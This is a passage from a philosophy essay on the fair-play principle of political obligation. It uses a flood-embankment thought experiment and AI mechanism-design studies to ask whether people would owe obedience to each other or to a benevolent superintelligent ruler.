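If it did offer the choice, fair play might bind more people than it does under existing states. The households that asked for protection would have accepted it in Simmons's sense, so they would owe their 8 days much as Jones owes his share of the well.

A choice between working and drowning may still be free. Beth will die without the kidney, but she can still accept or refuse it. Whether the choice is free seems to depend on who is responsible for the danger. Hume's sleeping passenger would drown if he left the ship, but only because other people had put him on it. The households' choice would be similarly worthless if the ruler had caused the floods, or if it forbade people to build their own defences or evicted those who declined.

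Households that opted out would leave more work for the rest. If the embankment still took 8,000 days of work, 500 households would have to do 16 days each, and fewer than 267 would each have to do more than the 30 days that protection was worth to them. Klosko fears a collapse of this kind if a state excuses people who refuse consent but lets them keep its public goods, because refusing then becomes attractive. With individual floodgates, refusing would mean losing protection, and a household that valued it at 30 days of work would have no reason to give it up to save 8.

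People would still be unable to decline some benefits. A household cannot opt out of clean air, and one that refused protection against an epidemic might infect its neighbors. A duty based on goods like these would still need something like Klosko's argument. Accepting a service would also commit people only to the rules needed to provide it, which is much less than a duty to obey the law as a whole.

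## Whether the duty is owed to the ruler or to fellow subjects

Suppose that human officials run the valley's levy until the end of March, by which time 400 of the 1,000 households have worked their 8 days. A superintelligence then replaces the officials but leaves the levy, the rota and the fine unchanged. A household whose turn comes in April is kept as dry as before, and 400 of its neighbours have already worked a total of 3,200 days. It would be strange if the change of government cancelled what the household owes them.

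On Hart's version of the fair-play principle, a change of ruler need not affect the duty to obey, because subjects owe that duty to one another. In a passage that Simmons quotes, Hart allows that the rules may authorise officials to enforce obedience, but says that the obligation to obey is due to "the cooperating members of the society", who hold the matching right. Dagger (2018), in *Playing Fair*, likewise argues that members of a just polity must obey its laws because they owe fair play to one another. Aaron Ross Powell, a libertarian critic, points out that this is the main difference between fair play and gratitude. People who obeyed out of gratitude would owe their obedience to the state as their benefactor, so a change of benefactor would matter a great deal.

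This suggests a simple argument that a nonhuman ruler is no obstacle to political obligation. Under the fair-play principle, people owe obedience to those who restrain themselves for the common benefit, and in case 1, where the people do all the work, those are their human neighbours. Hart and Rawls set no condition on what kind of being makes the rules. If their conditions were met under the officials, and the superintelligence has changed nothing else, they are still met, and the household must work in April.

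Each step is open to challenge. McDermott (2004), in *Fair‐Play Obligations*, accepts for the sake of argument that people who benefit from others' efforts sometimes have a moral reason to reciprocate, but denies that this reason comes from a right the providers gain. If McDermott is right, the April household perhaps ought to work, but its neighbours could not demand it as a right. The argument would survive in a weaker form, because the reason to reciprocate would still concern the neighbours' efforts, not the ruler's. But the 400 households would surely feel cheated by an absentee, not merely disappointed, which is some evidence that they do have a right.

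Fair play may also place an implicit condition on the ruler. Simmons says in a footnote that only reasonably democratic communities are candidates for a fair-play account, because we can see political life as a voluntary cooperative venture only in those communities. This would rule out a superintelligence that nobody elected, but it would rule out an unelected human for the same reason. The condition seems too strict, because villagers under an absolute monarch can still take turns to keep a ditch clear, and one who never takes a turn cheats the others.

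Simmons objects mainly because he doubts that the subjects of a large state are cooperating. He accepts that fair play binds people who do cooperate.

### Obedience without cooperation

In 1979 Simmons argued that few people see political life as working together and making sacrifices for the common good. Governments look central and independent, so people who feel indebted for their benefits tend to feel indebted to the government and not to their fellow subjects. Simmons thinks the fair-play principle gets its appeal from small schemes that are cooperative in a strict sense, and that we have no reason to extend it to societies that are cooperative only in the loose sense of having useful rules.

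Simmons said more about the strict sense of cooperation in a 2001 essay, which Finley quotes at length. Genuine cooperators deliberately make sacrifices for goals that benefit them all, in the reasonable belief that most of the others will freely do the same. Most obedience to law comes instead from fear of punishment, habit, blind reverence for the law, or the belief that what the law requires is right anyway. In *Political Obligation and Authority*, Simmons adds non-rational attachment to a community, nation or state as another motive. Someone who refrains from murder because murder is wrong is not making a sacrifice in the expectation that the neighbours will make it too. On Simmons's view, a person who breaks the law therefore need not be taking advantage of anyone.

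According to Song (2012), in *Acceptance, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, Simmons also describes three ways people can benefit others without cooperating in the relevant sense. They might coordinate unwittingly and produce the benefit by accident, as if every household in the valley dumped its garden stones by the river and the heap happened to keep the water out. They might try to gain at other people's expense but help them instead because they are misinformed. Or they might help out of charity and be horrified at the idea of repayment. Nobody seems to owe a share of the burdens in any of these cases.

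Arneson replies that fair play is more prosaic than Simmons makes it sound. We owe "a fair return for services rendered" to the people who supply the services, whether or not we feel any common purpose with them. He also thinks that citizens of modern states feel more common purpose than is warranted. Song considers Simmons's three examples a serious problem for Arneson, who does not require people to know that a benefit comes from a cooperative scheme. But Arneson requires a venture that runs according to rules, which excludes the heap of stones, and charitable helpers who do not want repayment have presumably waived it.

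Song's own reply is that a tennis player who cheats acts unfairly, even though the players are trying to beat each other rather than making shared sacrifices. The game depends on people generally keeping the rules, and the cheat makes an exception of himself. Rival computer companies may also form a trade association to agree on technical standards. A company that knowingly and willingly takes the benefits without contributing treats its competitors unfairly, even if they feel no goodwill toward one another. Song concludes that the spirit of cooperation is irrelevant. The duty requires only a scheme that produces benefits and requires participation, and people who know about the scheme and willingly accept what it provides.

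Sport is an imperfect comparison, because tennis players choose to play and the households cannot choose whether the embankment protects them. But Song's examples show that people can treat each other unfairly without having common goals.

Dagger also rejects Simmons's demanding idea of cooperation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that a great many people take an active part in a cooperative practice without being fully aware that they are taking on an obligation. They do more than passively receive its benefits, but they do not accept them in Simmons's full sense. The Encyclopedia says that the fair-play principle applies if members can "reasonably regard" their polity as a cooperative enterprise that benefits them all. This is a more sensible test than how many of them actually regard it that way. A household that works its 8 days while grumbling about the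 government gives up as much time as a public-spirited one, and an absentee benefits equally from both.

If people's actual attitudes do matter, Song has some evidence that they are more favourable than Simmons supposes. In American surveys between 1972 and 2006, about 96% of respondents said voting was very or somewhat important, and 95% said the same of jury service. On a scale from 1 to 7, 91% rated the importance of paying taxes at 5 or more. Song takes this as a sign that most citizens willingly accept what the state provides. But these are attitudes to a democracy. A nonhuman ruler that made every law and judged every case would leave no elections to vote in and no juries to serve on, so people would have fewer occasions to act as fellow citizens.

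### A ruler that catches every absentee

Under the human officials, the risk of a fine was too low to make a selfish household turn up, so those who came presumably had some other motive. This inference fails once the chance of paying the 12-day fine rises above two in three, because the expected penalty is then more than 8 days. A superintelligence that watched the whole embankment could catch almost every absentee. Selfish households would then all turn up, so full attendance would no longer be evidence that anybody was cooperating.

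The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a related objection from Durning (2003). If people would get the same benefits from mere compliance as from obedience "because the law says to do it", there is no reason to think true cooperation produces them. The Encyclopedia asks in response whether a polity could survive if its members saw one another only as customers of the government who complied under threat. A human government probably could not survive that for long, because its police officers, tax inspectors and judges are people too, and if they also complied only under threat, somebody would have to threaten them. A superintelligence that did its own enforcement might not need anyone's willing cooperation, so this defence of the polity as a cooperative enterprise is weaker when the ruler is a machine.

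Someone who avoids forced work without being caught may still wrong the neighbours who had to do it. Imagine that guards force ten prisoners to dig a well they will all drink from. One slips away before the digging starts and comes back at night for water. The other nine have good reason to resent him, because they had to dig his share as well as their own. They would be unlikely to complain that he had disobeyed the guards. Compulsion does not seem to cancel what people owe each other for the work, but it makes a duty to each other to obey much less obvious.

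Simmons's objection might also be stronger if the households dealt only with the ruler. The ruler could send each household to a separate stretch of the embankment on a separate day and keep the rota secret. No household would see another at work, and some might never think of the others.

In Finley's example, Achilles settles near the narrow entrance of a valley and suffers painful wounds fighting off barbarians. Two farmers live further in, each unaware of the other. Achilles visits them separately and asks each to share the burden. Neither farmer means to help the other, but Finley thinks that both owe Achilles a contribution. Finley thinks they would still owe him something even if he told them he would happily leave them to the barbarians if he could, just as a customer has to pay a hot dog seller who is rude and wishes him ill. Finley concludes that we should drop the requirement of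 cooperation altogether, because fairness requires us to reciprocate for other people's productive labour, whatever their attitude to us.

Achilles does the fighting himself, so the farmers owe their contribution to him. What people would owe a ruler that did all the work is a separate question. In case 1 the households do the work, so Finley's reasoning implies that they owe each other a share of it, even if they have only ever spoken to the ruler. Even with secrecy, each house stays dry because of other people's labour.

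It would matter more if the ruler's machines would repair any gap an absentee left. No household would then depend on another turning up, and an absence would not burden the neighbours. They could complain only that the absentee, like Simmons's lawn-waterer, took advantage of people acting in good faith. Even that complaint would be weak if the households turned up only to avoid a fine they were certain to receive. So Simmons's objection may well succeed against a ruler that catches every absentee and can do without anyone's work, but it does not succeed against every nonhuman ruler.

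### From fair play to a right to rule

The prisoners owed each other a share of the digging, and seemingly nothing more. Jiafeng Zhu has argued that fair play in general is limited in the same way. People who benefit from a scheme may owe something of suitable value in return, but there is a "justificatory gap" between owing this and having to follow the scheme's rules. If Zhu is right, a household might skip the levy and compensate its neighbours in some other way.

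Tosi (2017), in *A Fair Play Account of Legitimate Political Authority*, tries to close the gap and derive a right to rule. Hart says people owe a "similar submission", which Tosi interprets as submission to the same rules. Households that worked on the dates the government chose gave up both their time and the freedom to decide how to contribute. A household that contributed in its own way would keep a freedom the others had given up.

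Tosi's example is a railway that trusts its passengers to buy tickets. Someone who boards without paying does wrong, even if they make up for it by being good company for the other passengers. If everyone could choose how to contribute, most would choose what was convenient for them rather than what the railway needed, and the railway would probably fail.

The second argument is better. Zhu could answer the first by offering to do extra work in return for choosing when to do it, such as 10 days in May instead of 8 in March. But if the river rises in April, work on the embankment cannot be put off until 1,000 households decide when it would suit them to help. Tosi's argument is less convincing where a substitute, such as a hired worker who came on the right day, would do just as well.

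If fair play does require people to follow the rules, it can give somebody authority over them. Tosi imagines neighbours who dig a communal well and let one resident assign emergency repairs. As long as that resident uses the power fairly, anyone given a repair has a duty to do it, and owes this to all the other participants. Tosi thinks a legitimate state is a larger version of the same thing. He gives it four moral rights:

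- a claim to obedience
- a liberty to enforce its directives
- a power to change people's rights and duties
- an immunity, which stops subjects from cancelling its other rights as they please

The power to create duties by passing laws is the hardest to justify, because a law passed this morning has not yet benefited anyone. William Edmundson argued for this reason that fair play could never support it. If the state sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour but everybody keeps safely to 65, fairness favours driving at 65. Even if people slow down to 55, their duty seems to come from the practice they have adopted, which the announcement merely prompted. Similarly, a man who falls into a river can give bystanders a duty to rescue him without having any authority over them.

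Tosi (2015), in *The Possibility of a Fair Play Account of Legitimacy*, replies that fair play justifies a scheme's rules as a system rather than one at a time. Developed schemes have rules about who may change the rules, and people owe it to each other to obey those too. If the valley's council raised the levy from 8 days to 9, the households would owe the ninth day at once, because the council would be using a power they were already bound to respect. The extra day would count towards the total burden, and the council would lose its power if the scheme became unfair or its benefits no longer outweighed its burdens.

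### Whether a machine could hold that right

Tosi holds that participants' duties to each other are fundamental, and that the ruler's rights derive from them through the scheme's rules. Someone who breaks the law therefore commits two wrongs, treating every participant unfairly and disobeying whoever the rules entitle to obedience. That could be the citizens as a body or, Tosi says, "only the legislature, the monarch, or some other office". He does not say that the office-holder must share the scheme's burdens, so at first sight a superintelligence would qualify.

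The duty depends on how the superintelligence got the office. If the council handed over its powers as the valley's rules allowed, the new ruler would hold those powers. If the ruler simply took over, the households would never have submitted to a rule that let it change the levy. They would still owe each other the 8 days, but an order to work a ninth would be like the speed limit in Edmundson's example, a proposal that creates a duty only if people adopt it. Tosi admits that fair play may not explain how a state first acquires its authority, and suggests that consent might, with fair play binding later generations. This leaves open whether people can owe each other obedience to terms they had no part in setting.

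Even a proper handover might not give the ruler all four rights. Suppose the users of the well let a lottery assign the repairs. When Maria's number comes up, she acquires a duty to the other users, not to the lottery. A superintelligence that surveyed the river and picked the dates could settle what people owed each other in much the same way. It would have its own claim to obedience only if disobedience could wrong it, and it is far from clear that an artificial system can be wronged.

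One way to find out to whom someone owes a duty is to ask who can waive it. If Anna has promised Ben a day's help, Ben can let her off. If all 1,000 households freely agreed to leave the embankment alone for a year and risk a flood, each would have released all the others, and nobody would be cheating, even if the ruler still demanded the levy. A majority could not do this, because 600 households that agreed to stop work would still owe their days to the other 400. Nor could the ruler excuse a favourite household from what it owed its neighbours, since Tosi assumes that those who hold such powers use them fairly. He might object that the ruler's immunity prevents its subjects from releasing themselves. But he bases the immunity on the debt that each participant owes the others, and it is hard to see what would be left of the immunity once they had all forgiven that debt.

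The ruler's nature could still matter, though less obviously. In his 2015 paper, Tosi follows Hart in holding that a rule exists only if somebody regards it as something people ought to follow, not just as a guide to what they will do. Most participants in a simple scheme must regard its rules this way, but in a legal system only the officials must, and everyone else need only recognise which rules are valid. Existing states can therefore function with fairly apathetic citizens.

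A superintelligence might hold every office in the valley and calculate which orders would keep the river out, without regarding anything as a requirement. The households would then have to regard the levy as a requirement in the officials' place. If they saw it only as a way to avoid the fine, there might be no rules in Tosi's sense, and so no duty of fair play to follow them.

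## Who may set the terms of a fair scheme

Brookes Brown also defends Zhu's objection that people might repay their neighbours without following the rules. Both use an example that Klosko discusses in his 2025 paper. John, a runner, benefits from a scheme to clean the local walkways every Saturday but refuses to join in. He doesn't want to free ride, so every week he bakes cakes and leaves them at the community centre for the cleaners, who enjoy them very much. He doesn't seem to be cheating anyone. If people can repay the benefits of law in the same way, fair play does not require them to obey it.

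*Impartiality and Fair Play Revisited* (Brown 2023) compares two further cases. Miguel jogs at night in a park that his neighbours patrol, but he never joins the patrol. Neda, who hates shovelling snow, wakes to find that elves have cleared her drive, and they bring her a reasonably priced bill. Many philosophers think that Miguel is free riding but that Neda may ignore the bill. Yet in both cases a group provides a benefit that nobody requested and then dictates what the beneficiary must do in return. Brown suggests that people act unfairly when they accept work that others do for their benefit but are unwilling to return the favour. On this view, Miguel could presumably return the favour without going on patrol. Brown accepts that the view conflicts with long-standing claims about the duty to vote and pay taxes.

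One reply is that contributing cakes instead of sweeping is disrespectful. Tosi (2016), in *Playing Fair and Following the Rules*, argues that people who enjoy the benefits of others' rule-following but will not follow the rules themselves claim a higher status than the others have, even if they contribute in some other way. As with the railway that trusts its passengers, the scheme might fail if everyone chose how to contribute, so John relies on a freedom that he could not allow everyone. But John could adopt the narrower principle of baking only while enough other people are willing to sweep. Everyone could act on that, since anyone who saw too few sweepers would have to sweep.

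*Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play* (Tosi 2018) also compares a scheme's rules to the terms of a contract. Someone who has agreed to deliver coal cannot send timber of equal value instead. Similarly, a person who takes a scheme's benefits but contributes in another form imposes her own will on the rest. The comparison is convincing when people can turn the benefits down. The households behind the embankment cannot, so it matters who writes the rules. A contract is a poor model of fairness when one side writes all the terms and the other may not refuse.

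### Clara and the red firehouse

Klosko agrees that John may bake cakes in return for others' sweeping. He requires that what people give be roughly proportionate to the sacrifices others make for them, and the cakes seem to meet this requirement. His "benefit condition" also requires that the benefits be worth at least as much as the burdens.

A demand can meet both conditions and still be unfair. Suppose Clara's neighbours spend a weekend trimming the local trees, then demand that she paint the firehouse red. The painting takes about as much effort as the trimming did, and the tidy trees are worth more to her than the effort of painting. Klosko still thinks the demand is unfair, because the neighbours chose both their own task, which suited them, and hers.

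Letting Clara decide for herself is not obviously better. In another of Klosko's examples, Dolores dislikes driving, so she repays the neighbours who take her children to school by writing a poem in their honour. Dolores may consider this hard work, but a neighbour who dislikes the poem may not. Psychologists have found that people tend to overrate their own performance and to judge moral questions in their own favour, so even well-meaning people will tend to set their own contributions too low. But neighbours who want a red firehouse have the same biases, so their judgement cannot simply replace Clara's.

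If a scheme can exclude people, they can negotiate what they contribute. Someone who would rather play the cello at a potluck supper than bring a dish can ask the organisers, and if they say no, she can stay at home. When nobody can be excluded, Klosko still leaves people some discretion over their contribution if they could do without the good. His local public radio station asks listeners for $10 a month. A listener who thinks the service is worth less may give less, even if the station would close were everyone to do the same.

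Klosko takes a harder line on indispensable goods. Alicia has to begin two years of military service at 18 but would rather make documentaries about the army. She might argue, as Brown does, that she should be free to choose while she is confident that enough other people are obeying the rules. Klosko replies that if the army needs only half of those eligible, exemption is itself a benefit, and Alicia cannot award it to herself. A lottery could distribute it fairly. This also answers John's narrower principle when the good is indispensable. A baker in the valley who stays in the kitchen because 999 other households have gone to the river has taken a privilege that many of them would have liked.

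People will still disagree about whether to have a draft, or whether to tax everyone at the same rate. Either side may be biased, and neither can prove the other wrong. Klosko wants a solution that is "moral rather than epistemic", meaning that people should stop trying to establish who is right and treat each other fairly by giving everyone a vote. Alicia should then serve because more people voted for the draft than against it, even if they were mistaken. He calls this an "epistemic sacrifice", since she must follow the authority's judgement instead of her own.

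This is a good answer to Zhu and Brown where the work needs close coordination, as on an embankment. It still allows some substitutes, because the households could vote to let the baker bake instead.

### A ruler that calculates fair shares

Suppose the superintelligence knows how much each household gains from the embankment and how hard each finds the work, and has no stake in the result. Does anyone still need to vote on the terms?

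There is a good case that members don't need to vote on the terms of a scheme if their ruler can reliably work out what is fair. Klosko's argument for voting starts from disagreements that people have no reliable way to settle. Two neighbours who disagree about the distance between their houses don't vote on it, because they can measure it. If the ruler could measure fair shares as reliably, a vote could only make the division worse. For example, 600 households might vote to make the other 400 do all the work. Those 400 would each have to work 20 days, which would still meet the benefit condition because protection is worth 30 days to them. Klosko admits that democratic procedures can go wrong and that serious unfairness may dissolve the duty to obey, but an impartial ruler would not have proposed this division.

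But Klosko thinks many of these disputes depend so heavily on subjective factors that, for practical purposes, there is no truth about them beyond what people feel, which would leave the ruler nothing to measure. This is plausible for Dolores's poem. Even where the facts are clear, the ruler needs a standard of fairness. Suppose that protection is worth 40 days of work to each of the 500 households on the lowest ground and 20 days to each of the 500 further up. If the work is divided equally, each household works 8 days. If it is divided in proportion to benefit, as Simmons prefers, the lower households each work 10.7 days and the upper ones 5.3. The ruler could calculate both divisions exactly, but studying the river further would not show which is fairer.

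Someone who believes there is a correct standard of fairness might reply that a superintelligence could discover that too. Clara would still have a complaint, because she would have had no more say if the neighbours had hired the best arbiter in the world to confirm that painting the firehouse was equal to a weekend's trimming. Subjects without a vote seem to be in the same position, however accurately their shares are set. Klosko suggests in a footnote that fair play may rule out non-democratic procedures immediately, because a scheme creates duties only if it is sufficiently fair.

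Clara's position is not quite the same as theirs. Much of her grievance is that her neighbours had a say and she did not. Under the ruler, none of the 1,000 households has a say, so none has imposed its preferences on another. Klosko is willing to consider choosing decision-makers by lot, as long as the system is suitably fair, so he does not think that equal treatment always requires elections. If Clara and her neighbours had all drawn lots for their tasks, she would have had much less to complain about.

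The households do share one complaint, because a ruler that never consulted anyone would equally neglect every household's interest in common policies that reflect its own values. This interest is part of Klosko's case for democracy. His earlier paper, *Fixed Content of Political Obligations* (1998), counts the loss of self-determination as a burden in its own right, which the benefits of a scheme must outweigh along with the work. Klosko thought the benefits of Nozick's broadcasts might not outweigh both, but that goods like defence were valuable enough. Under the original figures, the embankment leaves each household 22 days a year better off, and few people would give that up for a vote on the rota.

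The lack of a vote therefore does not seem to cancel the duty to share the work. It may be grounds for a serious complaint against the ruler, but a household that stays at home in protest leaves more work for its neighbours, who have no more say than it does. Klosko might disagree, since he now holds that authorities should decide by procedures that treat participants fairly, and he expects any alternative to democracy to treat people unequally.

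### Sharing rules designed by AI

The ruler might try to meet the complaint by predicting how people would vote and adopting the winning rule. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind did something like this on a small scale in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). They had people play an investment game in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, the players received coins and decided how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among them. One player received 10 coins a round, while the other three each received the same number, between 2 and 10. If the rule divides the fund equally, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin they put in, so everyone has a reason to free ride.

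Suppose a rich player puts in 5 of their 10 coins, while three poor players have 2 coins each and put in both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Equal division gives everyone 4.4 coins. Dividing the fund in proportion to the coins each player contributed gives the rich player 8 and the others 3.2 each. Dividing it in proportion to the fraction of their own coins each player contributed gives the rich player about 2.5 and the others about 5 each. People could defend any of these rules as fair. But contributions fell over time under equal division, paying by coins contributed left great inequality, and paying by fraction contributed gave rich players little reason to contribute.

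The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted, then trained an AI system to design a rule that would win these simulated players' votes. Its rule was broadly like paying by fractions, but gave almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. Real players then tried the AI's rule and a rival, and voted on which to use in a final round of play for more money. The AI's rule won 66.2% of the votes against equal division, 60.8% against paying by coins and 54.5% against paying by fractions. It had no reliable advantage over paying by fractions when the poor players had only 2 coins each.

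Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players for about an hour as referees who would divide the fund, and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Of the 244 new players who tried both a human referee and the AI's rule, 63.3% preferred the AI's rule.

An AI system can therefore predict fairly well which sharing rule a small group will like, but that does not show that the rule is fair. People voted for the rule they wanted to play under again, and three poor players could always outvote one rich one. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense. In the game, rich players had some protection because they could stop contributing. When the researchers trained a rule on simulated players who maximised their own earnings, it neglected the rich player if endowments were unequal. Real rich players soon stopped contributing, everyone suffered,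 and the rule lost the vote overall. Households that face a fine for staying at home could not protect themselves by withdrawing.

The players were also better off than Clara, because they could see how each rule affected everyone's payouts and could vote against the AI's rule. If Clara's neighbours had correctly predicted that she would choose to paint the firehouse, she would have less to complain about, but they still would not have asked her.

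A later paper, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour on a common pool resource problem* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), tested an AI system that handed out resources from a shared pool to four players, who chose how much to put back. The pool gained interest on what they put back, and the game ended early if it ran dry. The researchers trained the system, without using votes, to maximise the total that players took home. In the first experiment, 640 people played in 160 groups for up to 40 rounds, with 40 groups under the AI and 40 under each of three simpler rules.

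Players under the AI earned about 150% more than under the best of the simpler rules, which gave people resources in proportion to what they had returned in the round before. Their earnings were also more equal. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality on which 0 means perfect equality, was just over 0.2 under the AI and just under 0.4 under the proportional rule. The proportional rule tended to drive people out of the game permanently, because those who received little had little to return. The AI also often cut players off, but it soon let them back in. Equal allocation produced a still lower Gini coefficient, about 0.1, but mainly because the pool usually collapsed and left everyone with little, which shows that equal results are not enough to make a scheme fair.

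Although these players had no part in designing the rule, many of them kept the pool going. But this doesn't show that they owed each other their contributions, since people who expect to be cut off for keeping too much have a selfish reason to give some back.

### Letting people choose the standard

One arrangement falls between letting the ruler decide everything and voting on every detail. The households could vote on whether shares should be equal or proportional to benefits, and the ruler could then measure each house's flood risk and assign the days.

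Klosko's discussion of the COVID-19 pandemic favours something like this. He leaves it to experts to say whether a measure would work, and to elected officials to decide whether it is worth the sacrifice. Denmark largely locked down, while Sweden kept its schools and restaurants open. By his figures, about 132 people per 100,000 had died in Denmark and 235 in Sweden. He thinks people could still disagree about which country chose better. Some would accept a higher death rate for more freedom and open schools, so even a perfect forecast of the deaths would not have settled the matter.

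This arrangement seems to answer Clara's complaint, because the households would have chosen what counts as a fair share, and the ruler would be more like a surveyor than like Clara's neighbours. Those who lost the vote would also have the same reason to comply that Klosko offers Alicia, that more people voted the other way.

Someone still has to decide how a standard applies to particular cases. If shares are to be proportional to benefits, someone must decide whether a nervous household's peace of mind counts as a benefit, and whether a family that moved to the low ground last year, knowing the risk, should do more than one that has always lived there. A ruler that answered thousands of such questions would be making much of the law. To keep control of the standard, people would need the power to overrule particular answers and to change the standard once they had seen how it worked.

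Koster and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite division of labour. They deny that their results support "AI government", and want AI to help design policies that elected human representatives then carry out. People would then control enforcement, which matters if they doubt that the machine will do as they decided. But if the ruler really is benevolent and competent, it seems more important for people to keep the choice of values.

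### Shares that nobody can check

People who choose a standard also need a way to tell whether the ruler is applying it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers' minds are roughly similar to those of the people they rule. A judge's 200-page opinion may be difficult, but a diligent reader can follow it. A superintelligence might reach its decisions by steps that no human could follow, even with full access to them.

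People can sometimes judge an expert by results instead. Legislators don't need to understand every model a central bank uses to see whether it has met its inflation target. Rost doubts this would work with a superintelligence. It might change so much that nobody could say how things would have gone without it, and it could anticipate and shape the measures people used to judge it. They might not even be able to tell whether those measures were good.

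Suppose the ruler orders one household to work 12 days and the household next door to work 5, and explains that the first house is at greater risk. Neither household has seen a flood since the ruler took over, and neither can follow the calculation. If the division is fair, the first household presumably owes its neighbours all 12 days, whether or not it can tell that the division is fair. But Klosko asks people to defer to the authorities only on a presumption that they can rebut, for instance by showing that a decision is egregiously unfair, and nobody could rebut it if nobody could check the calculations. Accuracy would also not be enough for Thomas Christiano, a political philosopher whom Rost cites, because he holds that institutions must treat people as equals in ways that those people can recognise.

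The household can still be sure that it owes something, because it can see its neighbours at work on the embankment. But unless it has independent grounds for trusting the ruler, it has no reason to believe that it owes 12 days of work rather than 8.

Rost thinks a superintelligence's reasoning would normally be incomprehensible to humans, because it would lose its advantage if it could reason only in ways they understand. This is less worrying for a rota than for government as a whole, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Scheduling work around the river's rise and 1,000 households' illnesses, harvests and weddings might be beyond any human official, but each household can check its own dates in a minute, and anyone can check that every household has worked 8 days.

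Proportional shares are harder to check, so people might reasonably settle for a cruder version. They could divide the valley into three zones with equal numbers of households and set the levies at 5, 8 and 11 days. This would be less accurate than separate figures for each house, but anyone could check it by walking the boundaries. In the common-pool study, Koster and colleagues examined how their AI system behaved and built a simpler rule that they could explain. It performed about as well as the AI and was more popular with players, although this does not prove they liked it because they understood it.

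Rost suggests confining a superintelligence to areas where people can judge the outcomes, and having several systems check one another. The valley could also have human surveyors recalculate the shares of 20 randomly chosen households each year. If the surveyors could not even roughly reproduce the ruler's figures, the households would have good reason to go back to 8 days each.

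## When the ruler produces the benefits by itself

In case 1 the people do all the work. Suppose the ruler's machines gradually take it over, and let *s* be the share of the 8,000 days of work that the machines do. Each household then owes 8(1 − *s*) days a year. In case 2 the machines do everything, so the households owe no work.

| Share of the work the machines do (*s*) | Work each household owes per year | Extra work for each neighbour if one household stays at home |
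|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 days | about 4 minutes |
| 0.5 | 4 days | about 2 minutes |
| 0.75 | 2 days | about 1 minute |
| 0.99 | 38 minutes | about 2 seconds |
| 1 | none | none |

An absentee also gains less as the machines do more, because the time it saves is the same 8(1 − *s*) days. Whether the wrong lies in the extra work for the neighbours or in taking a privilege that they have given up hardly matters here, because both shrink together. At *s* = 1 there is no work left to shirk. A household that skips its last 38 minutes is still cheating its neighbours, though few of them would mind much.

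The formula assumes that the ruler lowers the levy as its machines take over. If the ruler kept demanding 8 days when only 2 were needed, the other 6 would be useless work, like the needless restraint in Simmons's lawn-watering example.

It also assumes that the people do not pay for the machines. The machines might run on electricity that costs as much as 500 days' work a year, which the ruler recovers through a tax worth half a day's work per household. Anyone who dodged the tax would leave the neighbours to pay more, just as an absentee used to leave them more digging. Simmons (1979) points out in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* that citizens almost always pay for government services through their taxes. The people stop sharing the cost only if the ruler supplies everything itself.

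### The restrictions that remain

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes two ways of contributing to a public good. People can give up resources, as when they volunteer for military service, or refrain from something that would do damage if many people did it, as when they limit pollution. Even if machines take over the work, people may still need to exercise restraint.

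Suppose 200 of the households keep goats, and summer grazing on the embankment would be worth 3 days' work a year to each. One herd would do no noticeable damage, but 200 herds would wear away the turf and let the river in, so the ruler forbids grazing. A goat-keeper who lets the animals out at night gets good grass that is there only because the other 199 keep their goats off it. This seems as unfair as staying at home used to be, so a duty of fair play can remain when the machines do all the work.

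It is less clear what the goat-keepers owe the other 800 households, which have no goats and have given up nothing. Rawls's definition would cover them, because it asks for a sacrifice from each person "or at least" some restriction of liberty. But a household without animals could hardly complain that a neighbour had failed to match its sacrifice. If anything, the debt may run the other way. The 200 together give up grazing worth 600 days' work to protect 1,000 houses. Shared equally, that comes to 0.6 days per household, so the 800 would owe 480 days' worth between them, or 2.4 days to each goat-keeper. (This supposes that the goat-keepers had some claim to graze there in the first place.)

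Some restrictions are different because a single breach would be dangerous. Nobody may cut through the embankment, since that could drown the neighbours, and people who leave it intact are not making a sacrifice for which they can ask a return. Simmons makes a related point about traffic. Driving on the left is not wrong in itself, but it endangers people once the law has everyone driving on the right. Drivers, including visitors from abroad, therefore have good reason to keep right even if they have no duty to obey the law as such. Rules like this would bind people just as firmly under a nonhuman ruler, because breaking them would endanger others and not because of fair play.

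Other restrictions might not be needed to produce any benefit. If the ruler banned whistling, people might make a real sacrifice by obeying, but their silence would produce no benefit for a secret whistler to take. Tosi could reply that fair play supports a scheme's rules as a system rather than one at a time. That reply works better for human legislators, who cannot help passing some useless laws, than for a ruler competent enough to avoid them.

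The ruler could make silence useful by threatening to abandon the embankment if anyone whistled. A benevolent ruler would not do this, but if a ruler did, the households might well owe each other their silence without owing it to the ruler, just as people who pool money for a ransom can owe one another their shares and owe the kidnapper nothing.

Better machines could also make the ban on grazing useless. If they could re-lay worn turf overnight at no cost, the goat-keepers would be giving up their grass without benefiting anyone. A ruler able to abolish the levy might in time lift many of the restrictions too.

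Finally, the ruler might make it impossible to break a rule, for instance with a fence that no goat can cross. The goat-keepers lose the same 3 days' worth of grass, but they are no longer restraining themselves. Hart gives rights to those who have "submitted" to restrictions, and a person whom a fence keeps out has not submitted in any ordinary sense. Rawls's definition also assumes that someone could free ride by sharing the benefits without cooperating, which the fence makes impossible.

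A fence differs from a fine that people are certain to incur. The prisoners whose guards forced them to dig a well had done the digging, so they could resent the one who slipped away. If one goat-keeper finds a gap in the fence, the other 199 may be annoyed, but they had not held back from using the grass. The lucky one takes advantage of their bad luck, not their restraint. They would have a better complaint if they had also found gaps and left them alone. Those who lose their grazing may still deserve compensation, but that is a matter of how the ruler shares out burdens. As a ruler replaces laws with fences and locks, its subjects have less to obey or disobey.

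### Achilles and the farmers

Perhaps people owe something to the ruler itself when it does all the work. Hart and Rawls were thinking of people who share burdens, but in Finley's example, Achilles alone defends the mouth of a valley against barbarians. The other farmers would only get in his way, and he would fight even if nobody paid him, because otherwise the barbarians would kill him too. Finley thinks the farmers owe him a contribution even if he wishes them ill, just as a customer has to pay a rude hot dog seller.

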